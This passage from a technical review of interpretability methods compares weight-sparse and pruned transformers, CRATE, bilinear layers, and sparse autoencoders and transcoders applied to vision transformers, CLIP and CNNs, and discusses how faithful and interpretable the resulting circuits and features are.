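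The LeJEPA study uses object outlines to teach a network a separate representation for each object, instead of relying on the architecture to discover the objects. The network needs the outlines only during training.

### When is the name justified?

Unlike a concept score, even a good slot has no fixed name. Slot 3 may represent a car in one photograph and a tree in the next, so an analyst has to work out what it represents for each image. It is reasonable to call it an object slot if its region follows the object's outline and its contents don't change when something else in the scene does. The outline scores above test only the first condition.

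A concept score has to meet a stricter standard, because people rely on its name without looking at the image. The simplest way to stop leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the class predictor separately on true concepts, so that later layers receive only a yes or no for each concept. But the encoder may still base its scores on the wrong features. A score for "has wings" could respond to blue sky and be right nearly every time on photographs of flying birds. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier studies that found accurate concept scores can depend on features unrelated to the concept, including ones in the wrong part of the image.

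To learn whether a unit named for wings detects them, an analyst has to separate wings from the sky that usually surrounds them, for instance with photographs of birds on the ground and of empty sky. If the unit's score follows the wings, the name describes what the unit detects. The later layers determine whether the name also describes how the network uses the unit. An analyst can check this by correcting the score, alone and together with a few others, and seeing whether the prediction improves. Similar tests apply to prototypes. Patches that match a prototype should look like it to people, and changes that people can't see should not alter the match. ProtoPNet failed both tests in experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, although its prototypes were pieces of real photographs.

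## Does sparser or simpler wiring make a network's computation easier to follow?

Designers use sparse or simple wiring to make a network's computation easier to follow, whereas they use concept layers and slots to prescribe its features. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, a billion paths lead to each unit from three layers back if the layers are fully connected, but only 125 if each unit has five inputs. Limiting the number of weights may also keep features apart, because spreading a feature over many units takes more weights than storing it in one place. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short comment on this approach, adds that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions, without the stray connections that superposition can cause.

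### Language models with few weights

The idea has had its clearest success in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. Training determined which connections remained within the limits they set. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

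The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was held at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuits in sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than those in dense models that predicted the training text equally well. Deleting only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

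The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that researchers understand a circuit than the circuit's small size is.

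These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues said it was still a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three language tasks. On two of them, all the sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense model, and on the third only some did. Drori then searched for a circuit for an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". So the search can assemble a circuit for a task that the model never performs.

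Layer normalisation, which divides a vector of activations by the vector's overall size, helps explain this. Deleting most nodes makes the vector smaller, so the normalisation amplifies the remaining activations, and a few nodes can have the effect that many had before. When Drori kept the divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, but the 16-fold figure comes from much the same method.

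Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. If r is the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, and v is the share that returns when it is restored everywhere else, the rule's score is

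score = min(r, 1 − v)

A weight passes if its rule applies to at most half of the text and reliably scores at least 0.75 on new text. One weight in the model from Gao and colleagues matters almost only at the words "import" and "from".

| Model | Wiring | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, same architecture | Dense | 1.5% |
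| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, but the rules fail to describe about 90% of the sparse model's surviving weights. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since the rules mostly refer to a word and its neighbours. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

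Dense models may be easier to follow than these figures suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Neurons could therefore be good units for tracing circuits in dense models, even if few of the models' individual weights have a simple description.

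### Do the weights form groups?

The easiest way to get a sparse vision network is pruning, which deletes the least important weights after ordinary training. Pruning isn't an architectural prior, because the network learned its features without a sparsity constraint. It could still make the network easier to analyze in parts if the remaining weights formed separate groups.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph in which units are points and the sizes of the weights are the strengths of the links. An algorithm divided the units into 12 groups, and the researchers scored the division with

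n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the link strengths of every unit in the group, so links inside the group count twice. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Suppose there are two groups of two units each, with a link of strength 9 inside each group and one of strength 1 between them. The n-cut is 1/19 + 1/19, or about 0.11. If the link between the groups also has strength 9, the n-cut rises to 0.67.

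Some grouping arises whenever weights vary in size, so Filan and colleagues also scored copies of each network with the weights shuffled within every layer. They trained fully connected networks on small images of digits and clothes, then pruned 90% of the weights. Pruning lowered the n-cut, which indicates clearer grouping, and networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, were usually more clearly grouped than their shuffled copies. In small CNNs, pruning also lowered the n-cut in most cases but gave no advantage over shuffled copies. Six large CNNs trained on ImageNet were more clearly grouped than nearly all of their shuffled copies, even without pruning. Inception-V3 had especially distinct groups, probably because its layers are split into branches, which are known to specialise.

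The grouping of weights also depends on the task. Fully connected networks had more grouped weights, relative to shuffled copies, when they had to find the last digit of the sum of two digits in an image than when both digits were the same and they only had to name that digit. This makes sense, because adding different digits requires processing each half of the image separately. But the groups are far from independent modules. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes pruned networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

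A group of strongly connected units may not have a distinct function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared such groups with random groups of the same size from the same layer by switching off each group and measuring the loss of accuracy. Unusually many of the strongly connected groups were very important to the network, but in ResNet18 the typical one mattered no more than a random group.

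They also synthesised an image to activate each whole group. In most networks, the groups responded more strongly than random groups did, which suggests that their units detect related features. However, the effects of switching off a group were not concentrated on particular classes, and in many networks they were spread more evenly over the classes than the effects of switching off a random group. The groups may therefore help an analyst find related units, but they don't separate the computation for "dog" from the computation for "car".

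### A pruned vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning a vision transformer's weights also simplifies its decisions. The main model was DeiT-III, a Base-size ViT trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, choosing those with the smallest product of weight and typical input, then trained the pruned models for two more epochs to recover accuracy.

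This extra training, called finetuning, changes a network whether or not it has been pruned, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same finetuning. In the original model, important neurons in the last block could separate their class from other images with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.791 in the model pruned to 70% and 0.773 in the finetuned unpruned copy. Finetuning therefore caused the loss of selectivity, and pruning appears to have reversed a little of it.

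For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about whether an image belonged to the class. The model has 74,160 nodes, and Zhang held all those outside the circuit at their average activation. To prevent the problem that Drori had found, Zhang never let layer normalisation divide by less than it did in the full model. Without this limit, the dense model's circuits became much less accurate while those of the 90% pruned models hardly changed, which would have made pruning look better than it was.

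A circuit can also look small because it makes more mistakes, so Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity. The measure of fidelity, Cohen's kappa, removes agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if a model answers "not an alligator" for 90% of images, a circuit that always gives this answer agrees with the model 90% of the time but has a κ of 0. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits until their κ matched. The dense model's alligator circuit shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

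| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Modularity gap | Class circuit, share of nodes | Shared core ÷ circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 0.177 |
| Dense, finetuned | 81.6% | 0.27 | Dense + 0.24 points | Not compared |
| 70% pruned, finetuned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 0.184 |
| 90% pruned, finetuned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 0.197 |

The modularity gap is the difference in n-cut between the shuffled copies and the real network, so a larger gap means more distinct groups. The shared core consists of the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits. The figure for the finetuned dense model's circuits comes from a separate comparison with the dense and 70% pruned models.

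Pruning doubled and then nearly quadrupled the modularity gap, but the circuits grew slightly and overlapped no less. In the separate comparison, finetuning alone raised the share of nodes in the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. This growth is too small to matter much to someone reading a circuit, and for a 90% pruned model it disappeared when Zhang replaced node activations with their values on other images instead of their averages. No version of the analysis gave convincing evidence that pruning made the circuits smaller.

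The circuits in the pruned models contain at least as large a share of the remaining weights as the dense model's circuits contain of its weights. They have fewer weights in total, about a third as many at 70% pruning and about a ninth as many at 90%, because pruning removed weights throughout the model.

Each circuit does seem to contain weights that matter for its class. Zhang pruned the model to 70% without finetuning, which cut its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage pruning did to that class's probability, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

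Pruned models also scored better on the deletion test for attribution maps, but they lost confidence quickly even when pixels were removed in random order. Following the attribution map beat random order by 0.18 for the dense model and by only 0.01 for the 90% pruned one, so the better scores came from the pruned models' sensitivity to missing pixels.

### Pruned afterwards or sparse from the start

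Zhang's result doesn't contradict the one from Gao and colleagues. Zhang hypothesises that pruning deletes weights from a dense network that has already organised its computation, and the units keep most of their roles. Sparse training, on this hypothesis, limits the weights while the features are forming, so the network can arrange its features to suit the limit.

The two studies also count different things. Gao and colleagues count edges, and by that measure pruning makes circuits much smaller too. Drori's comparison is fairer. It counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse language models on two of three tasks, but most of those circuits came from searches without the limit on layer normalisation. The studies also differ in the kind of data and in the share of weights that remain, which is as low as one in 1,000 in the language models and at least one in ten in the vision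 models.

Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights. In a related 2025 study by Golechha and colleagues, which Zhang cites, CNNs trained to have grouped weights had smaller class circuits, although the groups were no more specialised for particular classes. This supports the view that a constraint must act during training to simplify a network's decisions.

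### A transformer derived from an objective

Instead of removing connections, a designer can choose layers whose purpose is known from mathematics. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, started with a description of a good representation and derived a transformer, called CRATE, whose layers move towards it step by step. If the columns of Z are the patch vectors, the goal is to maximise

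R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) estimates how many bits it takes to store all the vectors to a given precision ε. Rᶜ estimates the number of bits needed when the vectors are stored using several low-dimensional subspaces, described by learned matrices U. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. A high score means that the vectors as a whole are spread out, that they lie close to a few simple subspaces, and that each uses few coordinates.

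The formula for the storage cost of N vectors of length d is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ )

If two vectors of length 2 in a plane point the same way and ε = 1, the determinant is 9 and the coding rate is about 1.6 bits. If they are at right angles, the determinant is 25 and the rate is about 2.3 bits, because the vectors span both dimensions.

Each CRATE layer has two steps. The first is a version of attention that reduces Rᶜ by moving the patch vectors towards the subspaces. Each head uses a single matrix instead of separate ones for queries, keys and values. The second is a sparse coding step, which replaces the usual MLP and rewrites the vectors with fewer nonzero entries. The model learns the matrices through ordinary training.

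The layers might not do what they were designed for, because the derivation uses approximations and training adjusts the matrices for a task. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) checks this layer by layer and reports that the vectors become more compressed and sparser as they pass through the network. CRATE has also been tested on a larger scale than most designs meant to be interpretable. Yu and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and report performance very close to ViT's. A longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) adds experiments with image completion, training without labels, and language models in the style of BERT and GPT-2.

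Yu and colleagues call CRATE "fully mathematically interpretable". This is true of the purpose of each step, which is the same whatever the network learns. But the objective doesn't specify which visual features, such as fur or wheels, a subspace represents, so finding out still requires looking at the images that use it. An ordinary transformer has the same limitation. CRATE may give better units to start from, since it favours sparse coordinates, but its objective can't guarantee that each coordinate has a single meaning.

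### Layers that can be read from their weights

In an ordinary MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit, which makes it hard to tell from the weights how inputs combine. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that multiply two weighted sums instead:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Every output of such a layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any output direction, one can collect these weights in a symmetric matrix Q and split it into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

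output = xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each term depends on how well the input matches one pattern, and the terms add up exactly to the output for every input. A B-cos network also gives an exact sum, but it uses a matrix that changes with each image.

For example, a unit that computes x₁x₂ has two terms:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the terms cancel. If both are 1, the output is 1. The unit therefore detects when the two inputs occur together, and one can learn this from the weights without running the unit on data.

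Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each class were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest patterns for the digit 5 matched its top stroke and its lower part. The top eigenvectors were also similar between training runs.

Reading the weights also showed that networks trained without regularisation relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used this to design, without running the network, a mask that made it misclassify digits. Adding noise to the training images made the patterns in the weights look more like digits, so the clarity of the weights depended on training as well as on the network's design.

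Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers matched those with ordinary layers when trained for the same time, and did marginally worse when trained on the same amount of data. In the models they analysed, which had 6, 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors approximated most output features well whenever those features were active, with a correlation above 0.75.

However, they needed sparse autoencoders, which depend on data, to choose those output features. In a network with one layer, the class labels supply the output directions, but a middle layer of a deep network has no such labels. The exact formula also becomes unwieldy with depth, because two bilinear layers in a row combine inputs in groups of four, and ten combine them in groups of 1,024. The eigenvectors of one layer must be at right angles, but the network's real features may not be, so even a short list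 of eigenvectors may mix several features. The method's vision results come entirely from shallow networks on small greyscale images, where these problems hardly arise.

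## Can transformers be read as well with other tools?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Pearce and colleagues needed even for language models with readable weights, are also the usual answer to the complaint that vision transformers (ViTs) are hard to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a 2025 study, accepts that single neurons in ViTs mix more unrelated concepts than those in CNNs. The answer is that analysts should first look for the directions in which the network stores its features, instead of examining single neurons.

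### Applying an SAE to patches

An SAE for one layer of a ViT treats each patch vector as a separate training example. In the widely used top-k version, a vector x passes through two steps:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. For example, if the scores are 4, 0.3, 2.5 and −1 and k is 2, the SAE keeps 4 and 2.5. It then rebuilds x as b + 4d₁ + 2.5d₃, where d₁ and d₃ are the first and third columns of W_dec. Training minimises the reconstruction error

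‖x − x̂‖²

The standard version keeps every positive score and relies on the penalty described earlier, which also lowers the strengths of useful features. The top-k version avoids this.

Because the same SAE processes every patch, each feature has a map of activations over the patch grid, much like a channel in a CNN. In a CNN, the SAE takes the channel activations at one position as input, so the method is nearly the same for both architectures.

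### What 6,600 features respond to

In the 2025 study, researchers trained top-k SAEs on every layer of three transformers: a ViT trained on labelled images, CLIP and DINOv2. They examined 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In a separate blind test, they rated a mix of SAE features and raw neurons as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups rated the features significantly higher than the neurons in every layer.

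The neurons in this comparison appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. Features have no particular reason to align with those coordinates, so these neurons are an easy baseline to beat. The hidden units of the MLPs, which gave Ghiasi and colleagues their clearest pictures, would have been a harder test. Ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features responded to things that people rarely name, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

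The ViT's second layer contains curve detectors. Each one responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles, like the family of rotated units in InceptionV1. A network therefore doesn't need convolution to learn them, which supports the view that they come largely from the training photographs.

Other features do reflect the transformer's design. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. A convolutional channel applies its filter at every position, so it doesn't have this limitation. Some features respond to a certain row, column or patch, whatever the image shows there. These come from the ViT's position vectors, whereas a CNN's position information has to come from padding. In deeper layers, the position features respond to broader areas.

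### Connecting the features

To trace how the network reaches a decision, the researchers linked features in neighbouring layers. They estimated the importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d as

I(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the class score and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The formula estimates how much the score would change through d if u returned to its median. Starting from the most important features in the last layer, the method works backwards and keeps the k most important features in each layer.

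In one example, a ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple through features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6 and round fruits by layer 8. A feature for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. In another circuit, colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, and line features combine into curve features, much as in InceptionV1.

The researchers tested the circuits by setting all other features to their medians. The table shows how much of the original class score remained, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0% and the full model 100%. Each figure is an average over circuits of different sizes.

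| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The selected features did far better than random ones, and better than neurons. The correction that removes noise from the transformer's gradients matters a great deal. Without it, an analyst could mistake a weakness of the tool for disorder in the network. The scores average over circuit sizes, so they don't show that a diagram with three features per layer, like the one for the apple, is 94% faithful.

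A circuit for "freight car" included a feature for graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet photographs. The researchers looked for misleading features like this in seven classes, using one image per class, and switched them off. The network's score for telling the real object from images that contained only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. This is good evidence that at least some features do what their names suggest.

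The method is simple because it averages each feature over all patches and leaves out the attention and MLP steps. A link therefore shows that one feature affects another, but not which step carries the effect or which patches it travels between.

### Splitting the output by layer, head and patch

The transformer's own structure offers another way in. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that every step adds its output to the residual stream. CLIP's description of an image is the final classification token multiplied by a matrix P, so it is a sum of the starting vector and the contributions of all attention and MLP steps. The attention part splits further:

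Σ over layers l, heads h and positions i of c(i, l, h), where c(i, l, h) = P · α · W · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector at position i before the layer, α is the attention weight from the classification token to that position, and W is the head's combined value and output matrix. CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so the dot product of c(i, l, h) with the vector for "a photo of a dog" measures how much that head and position contributed to the match. The sum of these dot products is the attention layers' contribution to the total match score.

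To find out which parts matter, the researchers replaced contributions with their averages over ImageNet. Doing this for all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. They then described each head in those layers with 60 phrases, chosen from about 3,500 to cover as much of the variation in the head's output as possible. When they kept only what these phrases captured and used averages for everything else, the Large-size model's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.8%.

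The leading phrases for some heads shared a clear theme, such as colour, shape, texture, place or the number of objects. The researchers used these themes to improve CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often misclassifies waterbirds on land. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the location heads with their averages, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 72.9% in the Large-size model. Removing ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so some of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads. In a larger model, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

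The sum over positions also gives a heatmap for any phrase. On ImageNet images with outlined objects, these heatmaps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM and 60.6% for attention rollout.

As with B-cos networks, the decomposition gives an exact sum, but that sum need not show what would happen if part of the image changed. The vector at position i has already passed through many attention layers and may contain information from other patches. The MLPs have a small direct effect but can still matter, because they shape the vectors that later attention heads use. Gandelsman and colleagues measured only direct effects and found no single theme for many of the heads.

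ResNets also have residual connections, but the standard ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition, which prevents such a simple split. The transformer's architecture is easier to analyze in this respect, although its designers didn't add residual connections for that purpose.

### Replacing the MLPs

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to describe the MLPs that this decomposition leaves unexplained. An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations from themselves, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, features from earlier layers can contribute as well:

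ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢ Wᵢⱼ, summed over layers i ≤ j

where zᵢ contains the active features at layer i, Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix from layer i to layer j, and ŷⱼ approximates the output of the MLP in layer j. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, while keeping the features sparse.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on two CLIP models. On average, the transcoders explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. The researchers then ran the models with transcoders in place of MLPs, so errors in one layer affected the next. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for the transcoder version that keeps the 128 largest positive features.

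| MLPs replaced | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| All layers, classification token only | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| All layers, all tokens | 68.9% | 80.9% |

The near-perfect results for the classification token are less impressive than they look, because Gandelsman and colleagues had found that CLIP models lose little accuracy when averages replace the MLPs' direct contributions. In the more demanding test, which replaced every MLP for every token, the model with larger patches lost 11.5 points, so its transcoders missed something important in the early processing of patches.

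Chatzoudis and colleagues also used the transcoders to estimate how much each layer contributes to later ones. The reconstruction of an MLP's output came mostly from features in the same layer for patches, but drew on many earlier layers for the classification token.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used transcoders to look for connections that hold across images. If feature s writes a vector into the residual stream and feature t reads the stream with another vector, the dot product of the two vectors measures how strongly s can affect t. But two features that never occur together can have a large dot product by chance, so Chen, Li and Peng multiplied each dot product by the share of cases in which both features were active.

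They tested the resulting connections on 50 ImageNet classes, replacing the ten most important earlier features for each class with their averages.

| Accuracy after replacing ten features | CLIP | DINO | ViT trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random features | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Chosen by dot product | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Chosen by co-occurrence | 50% | 72% | 62% |
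| Chosen by both | 22% | 62% | 44% |

Combining the two measures clearly works best. CLIP's accuracy rose when the researchers replaced random features, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Chen and colleagues' description of these circuits as independent of the input is only partly true, because the co-occurrence figures come from data and the dot products alone did much worse.

For individual images, circuits made from transcoder features were more faithful than those made from SAE features in all three models. On Waterbirds, removing the background features that the transcoder circuits identified raised CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. The same procedure with an SAE raised it to 53%. Removing random active features lowered it to 22%, which makes this control stronger than the one for attention heads. Still, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders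 mainly capture the MLPs and reflect attention only indirectly.

### CNNs benefit too

The need for these tools is not evidence that transformers are harder to read than CNNs, because single units are a poor basis for explaining CNNs as well. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network whose units researchers knew best. The features included curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered. One unit that responded to object boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

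Another unit responded to curves in two very different directions. The SAE split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both. As Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double feature became weaker and the ordinary ones stronger. This suggests the double feature was a failure of the SAE. The list of features therefore depends partly on a setting the analyst chooses.

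Gorton found that features in InceptionV1 can spread across its branches. All the curve-related units in mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, but an SAE trained on the whole layer found no feature entirely within that branch. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights there. An analyst who studied one branch at a time would miss part of many features. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic comparison.

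Other studies of CNNs found similar results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *From superposition to sparse codes* that, in their earlier work on CNNs, combinations of units were on average more interpretable than single units.

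These results are compatible with Network Dissection, where rotating AlexNet's channels removed most of the concept detectors. Bau and colleagues rotated the channels at random, and single units can be much better than random directions but still worse than directions chosen to fit the activations. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used psychophysical tests with human participants to compare neurons with features from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs.

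### Are the features as clear as they look?

In an exploratory analysis, however, Zimmermann and colleagues applied the automatic score from their 2024 comparison of 835 networks to SAE features and found no systematic gain. That score depends on how alike the photographs look, so it may undervalue a feature with a clear but abstract meaning. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on people's ratings.

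In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature's activations can be predicted from a description of the feature. They divided each image into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature, guessed what the feature responded to, and then used the guess to predict the activations in ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

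The researchers tested three kinds of SAE on three transformers and three datasets. A matching-pursuit SAE picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left over. The last column averages the nine scores for each kind of SAE.

| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Variance explained | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 93% to 99% | 0.26 |
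| Top-k | 20% | 90% to 99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89% to 99% | 0.35 |

All three rebuilt the activations well, but none had features that were easy to predict, so low reconstruction error is not evidence of clear features. The usual measures of SAE quality also mostly did not agree with one another or with the prediction score.

However, an SAE with half or even a fifth of its features active is hardly sparse. The low score for top-k SAEs may reflect this setting rather than the method, since people rated top-k features well in the 2025 study. The captions also leave out visual detail, but they do carry relevant information, since shuffling them in one setup lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero. In a survey about two features, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. The comparison covers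 only SAEs on transformers, so it can't show whether their features are clearer than single units or than features from a CNN.

Some concepts may not fit in a single feature. A standard SAE feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose a network represents size along a line, with small objects at 1, medium ones at 2 and large ones at 3. No single threshold separates the medium objects from the rest, but two features can do it together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of this result in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They also point out that whether a feature seems to have several meanings depends on which concepts people have names for.

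An analyst also cannot assume that a second SAE would find the same features. When Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features through training in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, they trained a new SAE at every checkpoint and also applied the old one, because a feature missing from the new SAE might still be present in the network.

### Where a feature is active and what caused it

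Attention also makes transformer features harder to interpret. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active, but attention can bring in the relevant information from elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a CLIP feature for despair whose most active patch was in the background, even though the activation came from spilled pills and a frowning face.

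The researchers inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, they found few features whose most active patches weren't the ones causing the activation, and those few were active only on the classification token. The share of such mismatched features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. To find the real causes, the researchers applied attribution methods to the feature instead of the class score. Adding patches to a blank image in order of attribution restored the feature's activation faster than adding them in order of activation. Attribution can therefore address the mismatch, but interpreting a feature then depends on another tool.

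Convolution rules out such distant causes in early layers, but not in late ones, whose windows may cover most of the image. Early transformer layers lack this guarantee but still seem to have few misleading features. The two architectures may therefore differ less in practice than their designs suggest.

Tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) close much of the gap between transformers and CNNs in identifying what a layer represents. With SAEs, researchers can find edges, curves, object parts and whole objects in a ViT, and they need similar tools to find all the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a CNN. It remains uncertain whether the features are equally clear in both types of model, because none of these studies trained a CNN and a transformer on the same data, fitted SAEs to both with equal care and had people predict the features' activity.

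The gap is wider for tracing how a network computes its features. In InceptionV1, researchers could see how a large curve detector combines smaller ones by reading a fixed grid of weights. In a transformer, attention recomputes for each image which patches exchange information, and both the replacement model and the transcoders leave most of that step unexplained.
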